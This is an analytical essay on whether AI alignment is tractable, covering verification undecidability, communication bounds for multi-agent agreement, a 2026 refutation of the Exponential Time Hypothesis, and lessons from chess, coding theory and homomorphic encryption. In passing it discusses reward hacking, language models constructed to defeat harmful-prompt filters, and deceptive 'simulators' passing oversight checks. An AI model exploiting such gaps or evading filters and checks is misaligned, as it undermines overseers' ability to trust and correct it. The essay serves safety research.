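Rice's theorem (1953) holds whether or not P equals NP. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide which programs have a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. For any program H, someone can write a second program that runs H and then does something unsafe. The second program is unsafe exactly when H halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether any given program is unsafe could also decide halting.

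Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies this to AGI, meaning here a system that can compute anything a computer can and can rewrite itself without restriction. An obvious reply is that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a verifier could check any one finite system by going through all its states, but identifies two remaining obstacles:

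- Some specifications are PSPACE-hard to check, even on a single finite system.
- No algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether it holds on all finite systems of every size. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Even a single finite system can take too long to check exhaustively. Chess has about 10^44 positions, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10^27 years.

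Gumbau Mezquita also states that, if P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. A procedure that took 2^√n steps would be slower than polynomial but faster than exponential, and for n = 100 it would take only 1,024 steps. Ruling out such procedures requires a stronger assumption.

The paper then proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve a given safety property. A more capable AI supervisor doesn't help, because it has to solve the same problem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, though this does not mean that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

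The theorem does not rule out a system that refuses any modification lacking a proof of safety. Such a system would reject some safe changes that nobody had proved safe, but its checker need not be a more capable AI. Proof-carrying code works this way. Gumbau Mezquita counts it among the strategies that give something up, such as the freedom to make any modification at all, though a developer may be happy to accept that loss.

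### General verifiers and particular designs

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program adds numbers correctly. Engineers still build calculators that add correctly, and can prove it, because they choose a design that makes the proof manageable. Write V for a verifier and M for a system. The theorems deny

∃V ∀M (V correctly decides whether M is safe)

while a developer needs

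∃M (M is useful, and someone can prove that it is safe)

and denying the first statement doesn't refute the second.

The calculator example does not show that building a safe AI is tractable. A calculator's specification fits on one line, and people understood addition before they built machines to do it. Nobody has written a comparable specification for a general assistant, and nobody knows how to train such an assistant in a form that makes a proof practical.

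Neural networks for narrower jobs fall between these cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete. They also built a tool, Reluplex, to check properties of 300-neuron networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. Despite the proof, the tool worked on the networks they cared about, though not on networks of every size.

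Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable, cites the 2017 proof and a 2026 result that verifying simple properties of one type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder still. He defends worst-case analysis because a general guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. He also doubts that developers can rely on filtering a model's inputs instead. Sarah Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

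Those models, too, exist because someone designed them to defeat filters. Großmann exempts some narrow problems with clear targets, such as an agent limited to a list of approved actions. Such a list is easy to enforce, but it excludes much of what people want a general agent to do, and approved actions can still do harm in combination. His argument is therefore strong against anyone who promises a guarantee for open-ended use, but weak against a developer who accepts a restricted product or a measured level of risk.

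### Agreement among many agents

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) measures communication instead of computing time. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective gives a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of a task. The agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely, and ν measures how far apart those beliefs are. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' estimates of its expected value are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

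The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lie, and every message arrives intact. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), concludes from this that whatever is inefficient for such agents is "a prescription for what to avoid in practice".

The table gives three lower bounds, each up to a constant factor. The example uses 1,000 objectives, ten agents, ε = 0.01, ν = 0.5 and 2^100 states, and omits the constants.

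| Methods covered | Bits the agents must exchange | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All methods | MN² log(1/ε) | 660,000 |
| Methods that leave the agents' beliefs much closer than they began | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) | 710,000 |
| Methods that first build shared beliefs in a standard way, with each bit shifting the odds by a limited factor | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) | 6 × 10^34 |

The bound that covers all methods comes to about 80 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. It grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, so it becomes prohibitive only if there are an enormous number of objectives or an enormous number of agents who must agree. Nayebi similarly concludes that developers should settle on a small set of values and that oversight should focus on the states that matter most for safety. With those restrictions, Nayebi calls alignment "tractable in principle".

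The astronomical figure comes from D and depends on the agents starting with different beliefs. Aaronson showed that two agents with the same starting beliefs need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of states. With both tolerances at 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages.

The model that Nayebi calls a best case has ideal agents, but its proofs use objectives and starting beliefs constructed to be as difficult as possible. Real tasks can be much easier, as house-building in Minecraft was for Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant. The principle is a good reason to avoid designs that need agreement about everything, but it doesn't imply that less ambitious designs will fail. Many designs don't need agreement. For example, an assistant that asks before it acts doesn't have to share its user's estimate of every objective.

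Nayebi also studies agents with limited computing power, who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. With two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, the stated running time is over 10^(10^13) steps. That figure is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that every method would be that slow.

A separate lower bound applies to all protocols of this sampling type. If two agents differ only about a state with very small probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples to notice, or about 3 × 10^43 when ν is e^−100. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The theorem shows that sampling will miss some disagreements, but it doesn't show whether a trained system would find those states and exploit them.

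### Whether learning can produce human-like AI

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about capability in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagined an engineer who can sample freely from records of human behaviour and wants a program of limited size that behaves like a person. The program only has to match human behaviour slightly more often than chance. They proved that a tractable method of finding such a program would also solve an NP-hard problem, and concluded that nobody can build human-like AI this way in practice.

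Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It lets the pairs of situations and behaviours follow any distribution, whereas human behaviour follows a particular one. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn, and account for the kinds of pattern that a given learning system learns easily. If the proof could validly allow any distribution, the same reasoning would show that no network can learn to read handwritten digits.

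Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a broader version of the argument, that hard problems will keep AI from becoming very powerful. A system rarely has to solve the worst case of a problem exactly. It may accept an approximate answer, face mostly typical cases, or change the problem. For example, a delivery driver with 20 stops has about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, and finding the shortest route is NP-hard in general. Yet when distances behave as they do on a map, a polynomial-time method always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, and good software usually gets much closer.

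These replies help capability more than safety. A route that is 1% too long uses 1% more fuel, but a model that behaves well on 99% of requests may do something disastrous on the rest. Changing the problem applies better to safety, because developers choose what to build and where to use it.

### A hardness assumption that failed

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known assumptions behind hardness results, turned out to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "this or this or this". Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Under a stronger version, SETH, no algorithm does much better than trying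 all 2^n settings as the conditions get longer.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH. He thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon, and it lasted another ten years.

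Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, which takes

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input. The exponent eventually falls below cn for every c above zero, which refutes both hypotheses. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, whose core algorithm a Claude model found without human input. Both companies' proofs have versions in Lean, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler ones.

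Many lower bounds had assumed ETH or SETH. For example, if ETH were true, finding the largest clique (a set of points that are all linked to each other) in a network of n points would take exponential time. But anyone can rewrite that problem as a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to n, so the new algorithm makes this bound false. Other bounds have lost their support but could still be true. For example, a much faster way to compute edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into another, would have refuted SETH, but refuting SETH doesn't provide a faster way to compute it.

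| Lower bound | What it assumed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest clique among n points takes exponential time | ETH | False |
| Finding a clique of k points takes n to a power proportional to k | ETH | Unsupported |
| Computing edit distance takes about n² steps | SETH | Unsupported |
| Verifying safety on every input takes more than polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Conditional, as before |
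| No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe | Nothing unproved | Stands |
| Agreement takes at least MN² log(1/ε) bits, up to a constant | Nothing unproved | Stands |

The lower bound for debate also holds, because it limits the number of questions about human judgement, not the number of computing steps. None of the main alignment theorems assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). But people who took "coNP-complete" to mean that a check would take longer than the universe will last were assuming something closer to ETH than to P ≠ NP, because a problem outside P can still have an algorithm much faster than exponential.

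P versus NP remains open. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note Gasarch wrote about two years earlier, which gives two reasons to believe that P and NP differ. The first is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for problems like 3-SAT. The second, which he found more convincing, is that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. For narrower conjectures about particular problems, he had little evidence beyond the failed attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows how weak that kind of evidence can be, especially now that AI systems can try approaches that people missed.

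The refutation has made no practical difference to solving 3-SAT. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the refutation's own parameters that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input that large. Even if the hidden constant in the formula were 1, the exponent for a million variables would be about 967,000 instead of a million. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search methods that practical solvers use.

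Those solvers had long handled many large problems while ETH was still widely believed. Fortnow points to a more striking case in mathematics. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Nobody has shown that P equals NP, but AI systems now find proofs of major theorems. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in his papers. He now says that, apart from breaking codes, the world is running out of problems that still need P to equal NP.

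## Weighing existence claims against evidence of cost

OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm proves that a faster-than-exponential method exists, but it doesn't make any working solver faster. An engineer might conclude that such results are useless. Defenders of these results reply, usually citing computer chess, that people seldom build something practical until they know how they would do it with unlimited resources.

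### Chess on an impossible computer

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But as MIRI recounts, he began by arguing that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while a chess player is free to choose among many moves.

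Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explained how a machine could play perfectly. The machine would list every legal move, then every reply, and continue until each line of play ended in a win, a loss or a draw. It would then work backwards to find the best move. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Every chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. Claude Shannon described this as "of the nature of an existence theorem" and then estimated how much computation it would take to apply. With about 30 legal moves per turn, a move and its reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, so a 40-move game gives 10^120 lines of play. A machine that examined one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

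Shannon proposed settling for good play. The program would look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions, counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for things like mobility. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, in 1997, and that needed further ideas about which lines a program can safely skip.

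Shannon also noticed that Poe wrongly assumed a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that sometimes wins. Because of this assumption, Poe took the Turk's occasional losses as evidence of a human operator.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this approach unbounded analysis. He argues that someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem involves, as Poe was. MIRI used this test to choose its research problems. In one of its examples, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. MIRI said nobody knew how to write that program.

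Researchers did know how to write a program that earns as much reward as possible. Yudkowsky (2015) describes AIXI, Marcus Hutter's design for an agent that predicts with the universal prior and looks for the strategy that will earn the most reward. The design fits in a single equation, though no computer could run it. If an indestructible box scored the agent's answers to questions about pictures, the agent would learn to answer them very well. But no such box measures diamond, so the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and keep track of them after discovering that atoms are made of smaller particles. More computing power would not solve this, so the exercise had identified a missing idea. Christiano and colleagues later faced a similar difficulty with the diamond in the vault.

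Shannon's existence theorem guarantees a perfect strategy for both chess and Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, regardless of how much computation the strategy requires. A player can find out who is winning at Nim by writing the size of each pile in binary, one above another. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, which put two 1s in each column, so the player to move is losing. By 1950 someone had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly. Following the perfect strategy takes a few additions in Nim, but in chess it takes a search through 10^120 lines of play.

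### What a relaxed problem can show

Wentworth describes the general method as problem relaxation. A researcher drops a constraint, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the original one. Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. This is the logic behind Nayebi's principle about ideal agents. Solving the relaxed problem, however, doesn't guarantee that researchers can solve the original.

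Researchers usually know only that nobody has found a solution to the relaxed problem, which was also true of chess in 1836. Wentworth therefore calls such a problem a good candidate for being hard.

The limit on computing power isn't always the right constraint to drop. In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, Alexander Turner describes trying in 2018 to define an AI's harmful side effects. Assuming infinite computing power didn't help. When he instead assumed that someone had written down human preferences in full, it seemed almost obvious that a harmful effect is one that reduces how well those preferences can be satisfied. To remove this unrealistic assumption, he proposed penalising an AI for changing its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Over a year later, he said that the proposal had loopholes but still thought it was worth pursuing.

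Turner warns against assuming away all of a problem's difficulty. In 2019 he assumed away some of the difficulty of instrumental convergence by starting with small, fully predictable environments. This work led to the theorem about power-seeking, which assumes optimal behaviour and which he later regretted.

Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can run code written for an imaginary computer, so a theorist may not notice an omission that a programmer would often discover when the program failed. The original debate theorem, for example, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which hid the problem of obfuscated arguments.

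Donald Hobson, commenting on Wentworth's post, gave another reason to begin with unlimited resources. He expected most good finite algorithms to approach some simple ideal as their resources grow, so the ideal is a good place to start looking for them. The ideal is also easier to find. Brute-force search, for instance, is much simpler than backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each weight in a neural network.

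Chess fits Hobson's claim well, because Shannon's practical program becomes the perfect one if it searches to the end of the game. The parity problem fits it less well. Gaussian elimination uses the fact that the labels are linear equations, which the brute-force method of trying every set of bits ignores, so it isn't a shortened version of that method.

### How long the gaps lasted

In 1948 Shannon proved that people can send messages over a noisy channel with almost no errors, at any rate below a limit that depends on the channel. The sender adds redundancy, using an error-correcting code. According to *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006), a long code chosen at random will very probably work, so finding a good code was never hard. The difficulty was decoding. There are 2^k possible messages of k bits, and the obvious decoder compares the noisy signal with all of them, which takes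 64 comparisons for 6 bits but about 10^301 for 1,000 bits.

For decades, practical codes may have reached only about half of Shannon's limit. MIT News reports that Robert Gallager, in a 1960 doctoral thesis, designed codes meant to be easier to decode. Extra bits record whether small groups of message bits add up to an odd or even number, and the decoder revises its guesses until they match those records. Even this decoding was too complicated for the hardware of the time. Gallager showed that more complicated versions could reach the limit, but thought that "you would probably never decode it".

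In 1993 Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux presented turbo codes, which came very close to the limit and also worked by repeated guessing. They had developed the codes largely by trial and error and couldn't fully explain why they worked. Researchers looking for an explanation found that Gallager's codes were at least as good, and phones now contain chips that decode them. Costello and Forney's history gives Hobson some support, because the field spent its first decades mainly on algebraic codes, but the codes that reached the limit came from a line of work closer to Shannon's random ones.

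Fully homomorphic encryption lets someone perform any computation on data without decrypting it. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested the idea in 1978 but, as Craig Gentry recounts, couldn't find a secure scheme. Gentry proved it was possible in 2009 by finding one. Schneier, in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, admired the result but called the scheme "completely impractical". Gentry estimated that a Google search with encrypted keywords would take about a trillion times as much computing time. Schneier considered this an inherent limitation of the algorithm and didn't expect the promised uses in his lifetime.

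By 2024 Apple was using homomorphic encryption in its products. A phone can look up a caller's number, or identify a landmark in a photo, without revealing the number or the photo to Apple's server. *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* traces Apple's scheme to two papers from 2012. Schneier may have been right about Gentry's algorithm, but other researchers had designed better ones.

Apple also made the task smaller. The phone reduces part of the photo to a list of low-precision numbers, and the server searches only the most relevant section of its database. The choice of section could reveal something about the photo, so the phone mixes in fake queries and sends all the queries through a relay that hides the phone's address.

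General computation on encrypted data remains slow. A 2026 report from IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, puts the slowdown on ordinary processors at thousands to tens of thousands of times. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* gives Intel's figures for a specialised chip, which performs seven basic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a server processor. If whole programs sped up by the same factors, a 10,000-fold slowdown would shrink to about 2- to 9-fold, but whole programs may well gain less.

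An existence proof can also lead to more efficient methods by attracting people to the problem. In 2009, Kevin Peterson, a reader of Schneier's post, predicted that researchers would now look for more practical schemes, a search that had previously seemed "a fools errand".

The gap between possibility and practicality was even larger for probabilistically checkable proofs. These let a weak computer check the work of a powerful, untrusted one. The powerful computer writes a proof in a form that spreads any mistake across many places, so the weak one can catch it by reading a few at random. Walfish and Blumberg (2015), in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, quote a 1991 paper in which a single reliable PC monitors "a herd of supercomputers". But *Resolving the conflict between generality and plausibility in verified computation* estimates that a naive implementation would need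 hundreds of trillions of CPU-years or more to verify simple computations.

Researchers then found more compact ways to encode programs, checked many computations in one batch, and moved much of the work into a setup stage. By December 2025, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2025), related systems could prove 99% of the blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, in under 10 seconds each. The time per proof had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and the cost 45-fold. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports proving 99% of blocks within 9.7 seconds on four graphics processors. However, many of these systems still rely on unproved mathematical conjectures for their security, which developers can't measure by running the system as they can its speed.

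Some algorithms are fast only on inputs too large to exist, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is an extreme case.

| Possible in principle | Practical version | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect chess (1950) | A program beats the world champion (1997) | Partial search, approximate scoring and faster machines |
| Codes near Shannon's limit (1948) | Turbo codes (1993) | Decoding by repeated guesses |
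| Computing on encrypted data (2009) | Private lookups on phones (by 2024) | Better schemes and narrower tasks |
| Checking a computation from a few samples (1991) | Proofs of Ethereum blocks in seconds (2025) | Better encodings, new proof systems and parallel hardware |
| 3-SAT in less than exponential time (2026) | None | Still open |

This record can't establish how often such gaps close, because people remember the successes. The practical versions also often do less than the original results showed was possible. Deep Blue didn't play perfect chess, and Apple's servers don't run arbitrary programs on encrypted data. A weaker version was good enough for these purposes, but it may not be good enough for a safety guarantee.

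The delay between an existence proof and a working solution also matters. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any of the difficulties he lists would be impossible to overcome with 100 years and unlimited retries. He expects researchers to have much less time and to need a solution that works on the first critical attempt. Coding theorists took 45 years to get close to Shannon's limit, and they could retry as often as they liked. AI may shorten such delays, as it has for formal proofs, but an existence proof doesn't establish that a solution will arrive in time.

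### A worked example

Suppose a researcher thinks a proposed alignment method has a 20% chance of being tractable, and then someone proves that a solution exists. How much the proof should raise that estimate depends on how often such proofs are also found for intractable methods. If they are found for every tractable method and 80% of intractable ones, the estimate should rise only to about 24%.

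Out of 100 similar proposals, 20 are tractable and all of these have existence proofs. The other 80 are intractable, and 64 of them have proofs too. The chance that a proposal with a proof is tractable is therefore

20 / (20 + 64) = 24%

Next, a team builds a small working version. Suppose this happens for 70% of the tractable proposals with proofs but only 10% of the intractable ones, which makes it seven times likelier if the method is tractable. That leaves 14 tractable proposals and 6.4 intractable ones, and

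14 / (14 + 6.4) = 69%

The existence proof raised the estimate by 4 percentage points and the demonstration raised it by 45. The same evidence has a similar effect from other starting points:

| Initial estimate | After the existence proof | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 32% |
| 20% | 24% | 69% |
| 50% | 56% | 90% |

Nobody has counted real cases, so these figures are judgements. Writing them down still helps people see where they disagree. For example, two researchers may both accept a proof that a method can work in principle, but disagree about how many hopeless methods have a similar proof.

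For a very general argument, the share of intractable methods that have a possibility proof should be close to 100% rather than 80%. A lookup table exists for almost any finite task, including tasks no one could ever carry out, so pointing out that one exists provides almost no evidence of tractability. A more specific proof, which also limits the number of examples or the computing time needed, deserves more weight because far fewer intractable methods will have one. If only 20% did, and every tractable method had one, the proof alone would raise the estimated chance that a method is tractable from 20% to 56%.

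How strongly a demonstration supports tractability depends on the size of the problem it solves. For a problem of size 10, a method that takes n² steps needs 100, and one that takes 2^n steps needs 1,024. Both finish almost instantly, so a success at that size hardly helps show which kind of method it is. At size 20, the first method takes 4 times as many steps as before, and the second takes 1,024 times as many. Measurements at several sizes are much better evidence of tractability than a single example.

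Repeated successes count in full only if they are independent. A second, independent demonstration that was also seven times as likely if the problem is tractable than if it is not would raise the probability of tractability from 69% to 94%. If the same team used the same method on a nearly identical problem, the second success was probably almost certain after the first and adds little evidence.

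### When failed attempts count

A failed attempt is stronger evidence of intractability if the attempt was more likely to succeed on a tractable problem. Suppose the researcher thinks the problem is 69% likely to be tractable, and a search for a full-scale method then fails. If the search had only a 5% chance of finding a method that was there to be found, the estimate drops to 68%. If it had a 50% chance, the estimate drops to 52%, and if it had a 90% chance, to 18%.

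AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis in 2026 after human experts had failed for decades, so such failures are weaker evidence of difficulty than they once seemed.

A failed search by AI could be stronger evidence than one by human researchers, because AI systems can try far more approaches. But this applies mainly to problems where a computer can recognise a solution, such as finding a formal proof. A large search for an honest reporter might discard a good one or return a simulator that passes every available check.

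It also matters why attempts fail. In *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, Wentworth imagines someone who knows nothing about spaceflight and wants to put an object into orbit without a big rocket. Lifting it with a weather balloon and throwing it off a very tall tower both fail because the object falls back down. So reaching the height of space is relatively easy, and the hard part is moving sideways fast enough to stay there. ARC learned something similar by sorting the ELK prize proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them. Fifty proposals that fail for the same reason are weaker evidence about whether a solution exists than fifty that fail independently, but they reveal an obstacle that any solution has to overcome.

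### Questions to ask about an existence claim

- **Would the same argument work for a task that everyone considers hopeless?** If so, it provides almost no evidence of tractability.
- **What does the argument assume is free?** Unlimited computing power is a harmless assumption if labels are the scarce resource, but not if the debaters have to do the computing.
- **Is the solution hard to find or hard to use?** Good random codes were easy to find and almost impossible to decode. A faithful interpreter might be cheap to run and very hard to find.
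- **How does the cost grow?** Measurements at several sizes can reveal exponential growth that a single demonstration would miss.
- **Would a weaker version be good enough?** Chess programs can be useful without being perfect, but a rare failure may be unacceptable in a safety system.
- **How would anyone recognise a solution?** Without a reliable test, more searching can produce more convincing fakes.
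- **Who has looked for a solution, and why did they fail?** A brief search by a few people says little. Many different attempts that met the same obstacle show where the difficulty lies.
- **How much time and how many attempts are available?** A method that will be practical in 45 years doesn't help with a system that a company plans to release next year.
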